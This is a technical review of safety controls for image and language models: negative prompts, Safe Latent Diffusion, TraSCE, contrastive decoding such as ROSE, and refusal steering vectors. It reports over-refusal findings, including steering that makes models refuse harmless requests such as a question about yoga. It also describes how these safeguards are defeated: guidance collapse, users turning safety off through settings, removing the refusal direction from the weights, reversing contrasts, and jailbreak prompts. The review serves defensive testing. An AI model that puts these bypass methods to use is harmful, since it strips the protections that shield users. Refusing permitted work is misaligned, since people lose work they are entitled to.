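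Raising the guidance scale to strengthen the safeguard backfires. On one Ring-A-Bell set of 95 prompts, raising the scale from 7.5 to 20 increased successful attacks against a negative prompt from 27 to 47. Image quality on ordinary captions also got worse, with FID rising from 18 to 25. A higher scale can't restore a difference that is close to zero, and it also amplifies the part of the remaining difference that reflects the attacker's request. A user who raises the scale to get a more literal image may unintentionally weaken the safeguard.

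Safe Latent Diffusion is vulnerable only when the two predictions are nearly identical. Concept Removal Guidance avoids this problem because it doesn't use the difference between them as the direction of its correction.

### Anchoring on the unconditional prediction

The repair that Jain and colleagues propose changes the starting point of the formula:

guided = unconditional + scale × (conditional − negative)

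With an unconditional prediction of 0.2 and the other two at 0.5, the result is now 0.2. After a collapse, the step follows no prompt, rather than following the unwanted description. Other researchers had already used this formula to combine several prompts in one image, but using it as a safe fallback was new. When the predictions differ, the change is modest. The earlier example, with a negative prediction of 0.4, gives 0.95 instead of 1.15.

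Anchoring isn't enough when the gap is small but not zero, because the scale still multiplies what is left. The researchers therefore added a second mechanism. At each step, the software adjusts the half-finished image in the direction that shrinks the gap, which deliberately completes the collapse and sends the result back to the unconditional prediction. To spare harmless prompts, it multiplies the adjustment by a factor that falls as the gap grows:

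factor = exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

The researchers set σ to 1 for nudity, so a gap of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.88, a gap of 1 gives 0.61, and a gap of 3 gives 0.01. They named the combination TraSCE and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with published collections of hostile prompts. The middle columns give attack success rates.

| Control | Ring-A-Bell (three versions) | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnAtk | FID, ordinary captions | Seconds per image |
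|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85–94% | 96% | 99% | 70% | 16.7 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 23–42% | 52% | 36% | 9% | 28.8 | 6.8 |
| Negative prompt | 18–35% | 44% | 24% | 8% | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| TraSCE | 1–2% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 17.4 | 14.3 |

A plain negative prompt let through 27 of 95 attacks from the Ring-A-Bell set. Either mechanism alone cut the number to about 10, and both together cut it to 2. Anchoring alone took 6.8 seconds per image, a quarter longer than a plain negative prompt. A provider unwilling to more than double its generation time can therefore still get most of the benefit from anchoring alone.

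The repair also worked on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model from Black Forest Labs, where it reduced attack success on P4D from 49% to 3%. The baseline had no safeguard, so the result doesn't show how much the repair adds to a negative prompt on that model. Violence was harder to block. On 750 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, attack success was 95% with a negative prompt and 50% with TraSCE. Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting reduced it further, to 40%, but did more damage to ordinary images.

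Another experiment found that suppressing one kind of object with TraSCE made the model worse at drawing others, a problem that had not shown up in the FID scores. The researchers suppressed one of ten kinds of object, such as churches or golf balls, and prompted the model for the other nine. A classifier recognised those in 78% of images from the unprotected model but only 56% with TraSCE. An ordinary negative prompt scored 57%, so most of the harm comes from negative prompting itself. Two methods that edit the model's weights and use an explicit list of concepts to preserve scored 79% or 80%.

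All the hostile prompts came from fixed, published collections, and nobody in the study designed an attack against the repaired formula, so the low rates in the table apply only to known attacks. On three of the four collections, they are within about one percentage point of the rates for Concept Removal Guidance, which adds only about 50% to generation time. The two studies used different detector thresholds, so the rates don't show which method is safer, but the difference in speed is large enough to matter.

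### Models trained to forget a concept

Unlearning changes a model's weights to remove a concept, and a provider can add safety guidance against whatever remains. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the guidance often adds little and sometimes makes matters worse. They unlearned nudity and violence from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at four strengths with DUO, which trains the model to prefer the safe image in each pair of safe and unsafe ones. To each version, they then added either the Medium configuration of Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE.

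Their explanation is that guidance depends on the model's response to the words in the safety text. After unlearning, the model no longer associates words such as "nudity" with the content, so the prediction for the safety text should lie close to the unconditional one. In Safe Latent Diffusion, this shrinks the safety term. For example, if the unsafe value drops from 0.6 to 0.21 while the unconditional value stays at 0.2, the largest possible correction falls from 0.4 to 0.01. But the model can still draw the content, and a hostile prompt can elicit it without the words that unlearning disabled.

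The researchers therefore replaced the safety text with a learned embedding, the numerical form in which a word reaches the image model. They searched for the embedding that best helped the unlearned model predict the noise in a set of harmful images, without changing the model's weights. The search took about 15 minutes per model on one consumer graphics card. The table shows their results converted to attack success rates.

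| Concept | Strength of unlearning | Unlearning alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion, words | With Safe Latent Diffusion, learned | With SAFREE, words | With SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Strongest | 10% | 5% | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| Nudity | Strong | 7% | 6% | 2% | 16% | 3% |
| Nudity | Light | 28% | 28% | 1% | 32% | 4% |
| Nudity | Lightest | 56% | 52% | 6% | 43% | 5% |
| Violence | Strongest | 39% | 44% | 38% | 46% | 26% |
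| Violence | Strong | 25% | 23% | 19% | 21% | 7% |
| Violence | Light | 39% | 24% | 12% | 21% | 5% |
| Violence | Lightest | 81% | 42% | 24% | 43% | 17% |

In the violence tests, ordinary safety text roughly halved attack success on the most lightly changed model, so "ineffective" is too strong a word for those results. The nudity results for Safe Latent Diffusion are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the test used Ring-A-Bell prompts, and Jain and colleagues found that the Medium configuration barely affects those even on the original model. The SAFREE results are stronger evidence. Jain and colleagues found that SAFREE cut attack success on one Ring-A-Bell set from 87% to 47% on the original model, but here it increased attack success on two of the four models unlearned for nudity.

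The learned embedding lowered attack success in every row, with no change to the other guidance settings. That fits the explanation, but the researchers didn't report the same test on the original model. The embedding may simply describe the content better than a list of words does, whether or not the model has undergone unlearning.

The embedding also changed the images more. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original model's image, similarity for the lightly unlearned nudity model fell from 0.74 with Safe Latent Diffusion's usual words to 0.63 with the embedding. Shin and colleagues argue that the trade-off still favours their method, because it blocked more attacks at a given level of similarity.

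A provider that adopts this repair needs a set of harmful images to learn from and has to keep the resulting embedding secret. When the researchers used the nudity embedding as a prompt for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model produced a harmful image. An embedding learned on one unlearned model also worked as a safeguard on the other three, where attacks succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time. One embedding may therefore serve several related models, but a leak could also affect all of them.

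### Conflicts over shared settings

If a provider fills the negative-prompt slot with safety text, users lose a tool they mostly use to avoid visual flaws. The provider could instead join its text to the user's, but text encoders read a limited number of tokens. The code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the Hugging Face software to another machine-learning framework, cuts off anything beyond that limit. A provider that joins the texts should therefore put its own first.

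Safe Latent Diffusion avoids this competition for the slot, but the user's negative prompt still affects the safety term. MindSpore Lab's code puts that prompt in the unconditional slot, where it becomes the reference point for the safety term. The code also encodes the safety text only when classifier-free guidance is on, so a user who can set the guidance scale to 1 can turn off both classifier-free guidance and the safety term.

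Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* takes the safety scale, threshold and warm-up as parameters in the same call as the prompt, and a safety scale below 1 disables the safeguard. A developer who forwards every setting in a user's request would therefore let users turn the safeguard off. The defaults match the Medium configuration, which did poorly against hostile prompts. The default warm-up is a fixed 10 steps, so an image generated in 10 steps would receive no safety guidance. Hugging Face has deprecated the pipeline and no longer tests it, so any provider that still uses it would have to find and fix such problems itself.

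The guidance scale can also change how strong the safety term is relative to the prompt. In the formula from Schramowski and colleagues, the scale multiplies both, so their ratio stays the same. Shin and colleagues write the formula with the user's scale on the prompt term only and a separate weight on the safety term:

guided = unconditional + scale × (conditional − unconditional) − weighted safety term

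With the earlier values of 0.2 and 0.5 and an assumed weighted safety term of 3.0, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 2.25 − 3.0 = −0.55, the same as in the original formula. At a scale of 20, the original formula gives −1.8, still on the safe side of 0.2, but this version gives 0.2 + 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.2, so the prompt outweighs the safeguard. At a scale of 3, the safety term far outweighs the prompt and may distort harmless images. A provider using this version can fix both problems by changing the safety weight in proportion to the user's scale.

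In *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, Petsiuk and Saenko (2024) found that users who could combine several weighted prompts could restore concepts that had been suppressed by editing the model's weights. The same access would also let a user cancel safety guidance.

### A test plan

The provider should run each test on its own model with the safeguard off and then on, using the same random seeds, detector and threshold. Published results are a poor substitute because they vary widely between studies. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, Choi and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% against Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting. Jain and colleagues reported 52%, although they used a lower detector threshold, which should have raised their figure. For SAFREE on the same prompts, Jain and colleagues measured 36% and *Decoupled Safety Control*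 reports 60%.

**Ordinary prompts.** Testing with everyday captions shows whether the safeguard harms general quality, but it can miss damage to other content, as the experiment with ten kinds of object shows. The test set should therefore include harmless requests close to the forbidden ones. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) published 2,300 matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that can be used for this. One pair contrasts someone growing lettuce in a kitchen hydroponic system with a hidden room for growing marijuana. A good safeguard changes the image for the unsafe prompt without affecting the image for the safe one.

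Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are also a hard test for filters that block requests outright. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors on 1,600 such prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The best detector wrongly flagged 5% of them and the worst flagged 38%.

Published collections of red-team prompts, such as Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, are a useful minimum. Their prompts target older systems, so testers should also build new attacks against the complete service, with its safeguards on and the same access its users will have. Each kind of harm needs separate prompts and a separate result.

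Testers also need several images per prompt, because the outcome varies with the seed. *DiSCO* (2026) treats a prompt as unsafe if at least half of its images are unsafe. That rule measures typical behaviour but understates the risk from a user who keeps trying. A prompt that produces an unsafe image 30% of the time would pass, yet a user who generated ten images from it would have a 97% chance of getting at least one unsafe image. Testers should report both the share of images that were unsafe and the share of prompts that ever produced an unsafe image.

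**User settings.** Testers should repeat the ordinary and red-team prompts with each setting at the lowest and highest values that the service accepts.

| Setting | Values to test | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale | Minimum, 1, default, maximum | Safeguard switched off at low values; stronger attacks at high ones |
| Negative prompt | Empty, maximum length, hostile text | Safety text replaced, cut off or weakened |
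| Number of steps | Minimum, default, maximum | Image finished before the warm-up ends |
| Prompt weights or multiple prompts | Every combination type the service accepts | Safety guidance cancelled |
| Reference image or starting noise | None, ordinary, hostile | Unsafe content that enters without the text prompt |
| Safety scale, threshold, warm-up and description | Any value sent by a user | Service accepts it instead of rejecting it |

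Settings interact, so testing them one at a time isn't enough. Three guidance scales, three negative prompts and three step counts make 27 combinations. Generating ten images for each of 95 hostile prompts under every combination produces 25,650 images. Jain and colleagues measured 5.5 seconds per image for a negative prompt on a data-centre graphics card. At that speed the run would take about 39 hours, which is short enough for a small provider to complete before a release.

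For each prompt collection and combination of settings, testers should record the attack success rate and the number of prompts. Zero successes in 95 independent attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. *Decoupled Safety Control* also reports the detector's average nudity score, which can reveal a shift that a single cut-off misses. Human raters should check a sample of the images, including ones the detector passed.

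On ordinary prompts, testers should record image quality, match to the prompt, similarity to the image generated without the safeguard, and generation time. If the service also blocks requests, they should record the false refusal rate.

Comparing two safeguards is fair only if they do similar harm to ordinary use. Li, Wu and colleagues set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless prompts, then compared how many unsafe ones each caught. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text classifier caught the fewest, at 25%, and their own detector caught the most, at 95%. Their detector uses the model's internal response to the prompt during the first 15 of 50 steps. Guidance has no such threshold, but a provider can adjust each method until all of them reduce image quality about equally, then compare how often attacks succeed.

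The logs should also record the size of the prediction differences that guidance relies on. If the conditional and negative predictions nearly coincide in the failed cases, the likely cause is guidance collapse, and anchoring on the unconditional prediction is worth trying. If the prediction for the safety text stays close to the unconditional one on every prompt, that text has little effect on the model, and a learned embedding may work better. The Hugging Face pipeline returns the safety description it applied to each image, or nothing if safety guidance was off. Saving that field lets testers separate attacks that overcame the safeguard from requests where it never ran.

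## Using guided decoding to enforce safety in a language model

Guidance works on text as well as images because a language model also makes a prediction at every step, a probability for each possible next token. Guided decoding combines two of these predictions, one made from a prompt the provider wants the model to obey and one from a prompt the provider wants it to move away from. Sanchez and colleagues point out that a language model, unlike an image model, needs no special training to predict without a prompt, because its training text already begins at arbitrary places.

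### The formula on three tokens

The rule is the guidance formula applied to the logarithms of the probabilities:

log p̂ = log p(negative) + γ × (log p(positive) − log p(negative))

Here p(positive) and p(negative) are a token's probabilities given the positive and negative prompts, and γ is the guidance scale. Without the logarithms, a token's score is p(positive) to the power γ, divided by p(negative) to the power γ − 1. The software then rescales the scores so they add up to 1.

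Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. The provider runs the model once with a safe system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) and once with an unsafe one, and sets γ to 2. Each token's score is then the square of its probability under the safe prompt, divided by its probability under the unsafe prompt.

| Next token | After the safe prompt | After the unsafe prompt | Score | Guided probability | Guided, prompts swapped |
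|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| "Sure" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

After choosing a token, the software appends it to both texts and repeats the calculation. The guided model is more likely to refuse than the model with the safe prompt alone. Swapping the prompts makes it more likely to comply than the model with the unsafe prompt alone.

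Dividing by a very small probability can give an out-of-place token a high score. Suppose such a token has a probability of 0.001 after the safe prompt and 0.000001 after the unsafe one. Its score is 1, which would give it about a third of the total. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore added a plausibility threshold, borrowed from earlier work on contrasting two models. It discards any token whose probability after the safe prompt is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. In this example the cut-off is 0.06, so the out-of-place token is discarded and the three in the table stay.

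The same threshold can block a refusal. If a hostile prompt raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.9 and lowers that of "Sorry" to 0.05, even after the safe prompt, the threshold is 0.09, which excludes "Sorry" before the contrast can raise its probability. A provider that uses guidance for safety should test lower thresholds or exempt the usual openings of a refusal.

Guidance strengthens the effect of whatever differs between the two prompts. In the simplest version, the positive prompt contains the whole prompt and the negative prompt contains none of it, so a higher γ also strengthens the effect of a harmful request from the user. Safety methods keep the user's message in both prompts and change only the system prompt.

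### Subtracting an unsafe prompt

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, used such a contrast as a defence. Their positive side was the safe system prompt that Meta published with Llama 2. Their negative side was a "reverse prompt" describing a dishonest assistant that has to answer every question. They wrote the formula differently:

score = logit(positive) − α × logit(negative)

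At α = 0.5, this formula gives half the scores of the γ = 2 formula, so it ranks the tokens in the same order. In general, an α below 1 corresponds to a γ of 1 / (1 − α). Zhong and colleagues always took the top token, so only the ranking affected their results. A provider that samples tokens would get a weaker effect, because halving the scores flattens the probabilities. In the example, "Sorry" would get 67% instead of 89%.

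An α of 0.5 worked best for generating text, and an α of 1.1 made the model worse. This is because γ grows without limit as α approaches 1, and at 1 a token's score depends only on the ratio of its two probabilities, not on whether the token was likely.

With ChatGPT as the judge, the share of safe answers from Alpaca-13B, an early instruction-following model, rose from 71.5% to 85% on 200 dangerous questions and from 60% to 74% on a larger set. The baseline already had the safe system prompt, so the whole gain came from the contrast. The more damage a reverse prompt did when used alone, the larger the gain from subtracting it. On a multiple-choice test of values, gains for models already trained with human feedback ranged from less than 0.1 points (Qwen-chat-7B) to 3.7 points (Llama 2's chat model).

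Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, replaced the handwritten prompts with learned ones. They collected 600 answers to 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions. They then optimised the numerical form of two prompts without changing the model's weights. They trained one prompt to make the model refuse the harmful instructions and the other to make it obey them, while the model still had to answer the harmless ones with either prompt. The optimisation took less than three minutes per model.

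Across seven models and five sets of harmful questions, the average share of harmless answers was 71% with a safe system prompt, 84% after subtracting a handwritten opposite prompt, and 92% with the learned pair. Models with little safety training gained the most. An uncensored Llama 2 model rose from 50% to 92%, while Vicuna-13B rose from 92% to 97%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the learned pair also cut the success rate of a role-play attack from 78% to 23%.

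Much of this gain came from the better positive prompt. On an uncensored Llama 3 model, 97% to 98% of answers were harmless when the learned safe prompt was contrasted with an empty prompt, compared with 98% to 100% when both learned prompts were used. The learned negative prompt mattered more on the uncensored Llama 2 model, where it raised the share of harmless answers on one question set from 68% to 95%. But when the learned negative prompt was paired with an empty positive prompt, only 10% to 23% of answers from the two models were harmless.

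The evidence on helpfulness is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested three models on 100 general instructions and 100 factual questions and found little change on average, although one model's win rate against an older model fell from 92% to 85%. Neither set was designed to reveal false refusals. The researchers also describe the learned negative prompt as a jailbreak itself, so a provider has to keep it secret.

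### When the contrast removes refusals

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li et al., 2026) retested ROSE on models with more safety training. It also tested Llama 2's safe system prompt alone, so the prompt's effect can be separated from the contrast's. The table shows some results. GCG and AutoDAN are automated attacks that search for text to add to a harmful request. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

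| Measure | Model | No control | Safe prompt alone | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | Mistral 7B | 67.5% | 90% | 82.5% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 98.5% | 100% | 99% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% | 97.5% | 83% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 97.5% | 70% |
| GCG attack success | Mistral 7B | 78% | 10% | 18% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 5.5% | 14% |
| AutoDAN attack success | Mistral 7B | 76% | 61% | 25.5% |
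| | Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 52.5% | 21.5% |
| MMLU accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 28% | 28.5% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 56% | 49% |

On plain harmful requests, the safe prompt alone did better than ROSE on all four models. The two Llama 3.1 models refused less often with ROSE than with no control. ROSE was clearly better than the prompt alone only against AutoDAN attacks, which succeeded less than half as often. However, the researchers did not optimise the attacks against ROSE's contrastive decoding.

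Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe answers are particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3 models. This could make the contrast backfire. Suppose the model recognises the reverse prompt as malicious and gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, "Sure" 0.05 and everything else 0.05, while the safe prompt still gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At γ = 2, the guided probability of "Sorry" falls to 0.17 and that of "Sure" rises to 0.75, because the formula now pushes the model away from refusing. A provider should therefore run the negative prompt alone first. If the model mostly refuses, subtracting that prompt is likely to make it less safe.

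The measurement may exaggerate the problem, because Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. A refusal worded differently would count as an answer, so a contrast that pushes the model away from stock phrases could look less safe than it is.

*CARE* (2025) describes a variant whose negative side is an uncensored model, which is less likely to refuse. The software applies the contrast only after it detects unsafe content, then regenerates the last few tokens. The contrast therefore doesn't affect ordinary answers, but the provider has to keep a second, deliberately unsafe model on its servers.

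Contrasting two sets of predictions can also reduce false refusals. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) compares a model's predictions for a real image with those for a neutralised version. In one example, this made words such as "sorry" less likely. In another, where the image showed a dangerous mixture of chemicals, it strengthened the refusal. These are individual examples, but the method does not need the reverse prompt and makes the response depend on what the image shows.

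### Making a model follow its system prompt

Guidance can also strengthen a system prompt without an unsafe counterpart. Sanchez and colleagues used a chatbot's default system prompt as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one with an instruction to respond sadly, as the positive prompt. In blind comparisons at γ = 3, people preferred the guided answer 75% of the time for following the system prompt and rated it about as relevant to the user's question as the unguided one. Relevance declined from γ = 4 upwards. The prompts mostly concerned tone, and the researchers did not test hostile users.

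Mu and colleagues came closer to a safety test. They checked whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still followed system prompts from real products when users gave conflicting instructions. The negative prompt left out the system prompt or, in one test, only its rules. They also applied guidance to a version of the model they had retrained to follow system prompts. The table shows the share of cases each model passed with γ = 1.5 throughout, rather than with the best setting for each test. For the simple rules, it shows the result from the better of the two negative prompts.

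| Test | Original model | With guidance | Retrained model | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that fit or conflict with the system prompt | 52% | 54% | 66.5% | 66% |
| Unrelated tasks meant to distract the model | 63% | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| Simple rules under pressure from the user | 62% | 63.5% | 85% | 86% |
| Guarding an access code against attacks | 55% | 60% | 78% | 79% |
| Precise instructions about the form of the answer | 67% | 75.5% | 84% | 85% |

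Only the gains on distracting tasks and on the form of the answer are clearly larger than chance would explain. Scores on the two tests with many adversarial messages improved by 5 percentage points or less. Retraining alone beat guidance alone on every test, and adding guidance to the retrained model changed little. Guidance is therefore most useful to a provider that can't retrain its model, and mainly for stopping the model from drifting from its instructions.

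### Guidance in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models begin with a row of blanks, predict every position at once and fill in the blanks over many steps. Classifier-free guidance fits this process well, and *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that developers have adopted it to control text with prompts.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, replaced the negative prompt with a collection of unsafe texts. At each step, the software compares the half-finished text with every text in the collection. It averages the collection into an unsafe prediction, giving more weight to the texts that match best, and then corrects the model's own prediction:

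safe = model + β × (model − unsafe)

This is the guidance formula with γ = 1 + β. In theory, β is the probability that the current text comes from the unsafe set divided by the probability that it doesn't. Dynamic negative guidance uses the same ratio for images. Calculating β would require a pass through all the safe training data, so the researchers instead multiplied the average match with the unsafe texts by a constant. They applied the correction only during roughly the first quarter of the steps. Collections of 500 to 1,000 texts were enough, and larger ones added little.

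On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, the share of unsafe outputs fell from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, a small model, and from 19.8% to 14.8% for the larger LLaDA. These results used the collection that best matched the test prompts, and other collections gave smaller reductions. On harmless prompts, MDLM's text stayed about as close to the reference answers as before.

The method had uneven results against attacks designed for diffusion models. On LLaDA-1.5, it reduced the success rate of an attack on parallel generation from 44% to 29%, but only from 64% to 63% for an attack that uses the text around the blanks to force a harmful completion. Both results come from the best setting the researchers found for each case.

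When Yusuf and colleagues gave hostile prompts directly to LLaDA-Instruct, their method hardly changed attack success (4.6% before, 4.2% after), but the measured refusal rate fell from 87% to 7%. The automatic judges then classed most answers as neither refusals nor harmful. This needs explaining before a provider relies on the method, because the model may have given harmless replies, produced poor text or refused in words that the judge missed. The researchers acknowledge that their judges may be sensitive to style, and that their method is an approximation, not a safety certificate. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), on a newer form of guidance for these models, also reports that safety results differ between judges and that the benefit is limited in some settings.

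### The price of a second prediction

Guided decoding runs the model twice for every token. Si and colleagues measured 8.6 seconds per answer for Llama 2 7B without a control and 19.3 seconds with ROSE. Part of the difference comes from slightly longer answers, but the time per token still doubled, from about 27 to 54 milliseconds. The memory needed during generation, on top of the model itself, rose from 0.7 to 1.7 gigabytes. Answers took 8.5 seconds with a safe system prompt alone, so a provider should check that ROSE improves safety beyond what the prompt achieves before adopting it. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that language-model services have not widely adopted classifier-free guidance.

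The extra computation can be worthwhile for general tasks. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided models twice their size, which need about the same computation. They found no significant difference on five of nine tasks, and each group did better on two of the other four. But those tasks measured accuracy, whereas a safety contrast uses the second prediction to make the output safer.

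A high γ also makes answers worse. A small code model solved 11.0% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22% to 18%, which suggests that guidance also reduced the variety of its solutions.

Both the prompts and the contrast can reduce output quality. The safe system prompt alone lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 45% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and ROSE did not lower it further. On the 70B model, the contrast lowered the score by 7 points on top of the prompt's effect. Zhong and colleagues found no loss on the same test with two older models, so a provider has to measure the effect on its own model and include the safe prompt alone as a comparison.

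### Who controls the contrast

As with image models, users who can fill in the provider's negative prompt can replace the provider's safety text. Guidance that strengthens the whole system prompt, as in the tests by Mu and colleagues, also strengthens any harmful instruction a developer puts there. The provider can avoid this by putting the developer's text in both the positive and negative prompts and its own safety text only in the positive prompt.

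The value of γ matters as much as the prompts, because values below 1 blend in the negative prompt, as they do for images. At γ = 0.5, the probability of "Sure" in the first example is 51%, compared with 30% for the safe prompt alone. At 0, the model follows only the unsafe prompt. Zhong and colleagues observed the same pattern, with safety scores rising steadily as they increased α from −0.5, which mixes in the reverse prompt, to 0.7, which subtracts it strongly. A service that exposes γ should therefore reject values below its tested setting and cap the value to protect quality.

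The third kind of access is to the token probabilities, which a developer needs to build a contrast. Si and colleagues note that a developer who receives only finished text from a hosted model can't do this, so the provider has to run the contrast. Anyone who can adjust the scores afterward can cancel it, so limiting such adjustments is part of the safeguard. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that reversing such a contrast made aligned open models harmful, and that models with stronger safety training became more harmful. A hosted service can withhold the full probabilities, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can calculate them.

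## Building a steering vector for safety and choosing when it acts

Activation steering runs a language model once for every token, while guided decoding runs it twice. The provider computes the steering vector in advance, and adding it takes a tiny fraction of the model's ordinary work. A vector that makes a model refuse is also easy to build. Deciding when to add it is harder, because using it on every request makes the model refuse harmless ones too.

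### From example requests to a vector

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave the recipe that most later work builds on. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer, where the model is about to respond. They then subtracted one average from the other:

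refusal vector = average over harmful instructions − average over harmless instructions

Each combination of layer and formatting token gives its own vector, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidates. The researchers tried each candidate on 32 further instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best caused refusals when added and prevented them when removed, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. The vector's length is also a natural starting strength, since adding the vector once moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.

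The examples determine what the vector captures. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used only harmless instructions, each followed by the opening of either a refusal or a willing answer. Combining 100 instructions with 100 openings gave them 10,000 pairs. Their vector reflects the act of refusing, whereas the one from Arditi and colleagues may also reflect the harmfulness of the request.

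*Minionese* (2026) summarises later experiments that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the activations still indicated that the request was harmful. A provider can therefore check the activations for signs of harm and add a refusal vector when it finds them.

### A control that works in both directions

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the refusal direction led models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests to start answering them.

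Removal requires access to the model's activations or weights, and anyone with the weights can make it permanent. On 159 harmful requests, permanent removal gave an attack success rate of 79% for Qwen 7B. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 23% with its default system prompt and 80% without it. The prompt provided most of Llama's remaining protection, but anyone with the weights can leave it out.

On a hosted model, users can do something similar only if the interface lets them set the vector's sign or strength.

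### One direction or several

Later work found that a single direction is a simplification. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to features such as role-play or a hypothetical story, and some of them strengthened the dominant direction. Deleting the words that triggered these smaller directions made the model refuse less, even after the extra training. Taking the difference between two averages combines all of these signals into one vector.

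In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found a cone of directions with up to five dimensions. Any direction inside the cone controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

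Some of these directions work independently, in that removing one barely changes how strongly the others appear in the activations. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together suppressed refusals better than removing the averaged direction. Prompts can also suppress these directions. When the researchers used a model's internals to optimise text that suppressed one of them, the text jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A safeguard that monitors only one direction can therefore miss an attack that targets another.

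Optimisation also let the researchers reduce side effects by penalising changes to harmless answers during the search. Removing the averaged direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Removing the optimised direction lowered them by about 40% less. Adding the optimised direction also made models refuse more harmful requests than adding the averaged one did, at the same rate of false refusals.

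In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 vectors from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests beyond a model's abilities. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but steering with each one had much the same effect on refusal rates. They differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. One made the model stress that it isn't human, while others produced moral judgements or short expressions of confusion.

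The differences were larger for removal. On Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction built from one kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of refusals on a mixed test, while removing a direction built from all 11 kinds stopped 81%. A provider building a refusal vector should therefore include examples of every kind of harm it wants the vector to represent.

### Why constant steering causes false refusals

A fixed vector pushes every activation by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's position along the refusal direction exceeds 1.0. A disguised harmful request sits at 0.6, and a harmless question about how to kill a computer process sits at 0.7. Any push large enough to make the model refuse the harmful request also makes it refuse the harmless one.

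Joad and colleagues tested steering vectors on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unmodified model made the wrong decision on half of each group. At the strengths they reported, Gemma 2 9B refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts, depending on the vector, and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Across three models and all 11 vectors, the share of correct decisions stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, because steering corrected one kind of error but added about as many of the other. They conclude that such interventions are unsuitable as principled safety mechanisms. However, they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and applied the same steering to every request.

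### Steering only when a condition is met

Conditional activation steering, the method that Lee and colleagues introduced, adds a check. Besides the refusal vector v, the provider builds a condition vector c from harmful and harmless prompts. The rule is:

h' = h + αv if the similarity between h and its projection onto c passes a threshold; otherwise h' = h

The projection is the part of the activation that lies along c. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. If c is (1, 0), an activation of (0.6, 0.8) has a projection of (0.6, 0) and a similarity of 0.6. An activation of (0.1, 0.99) has a similarity of about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would steer only the request that produced the first activation.

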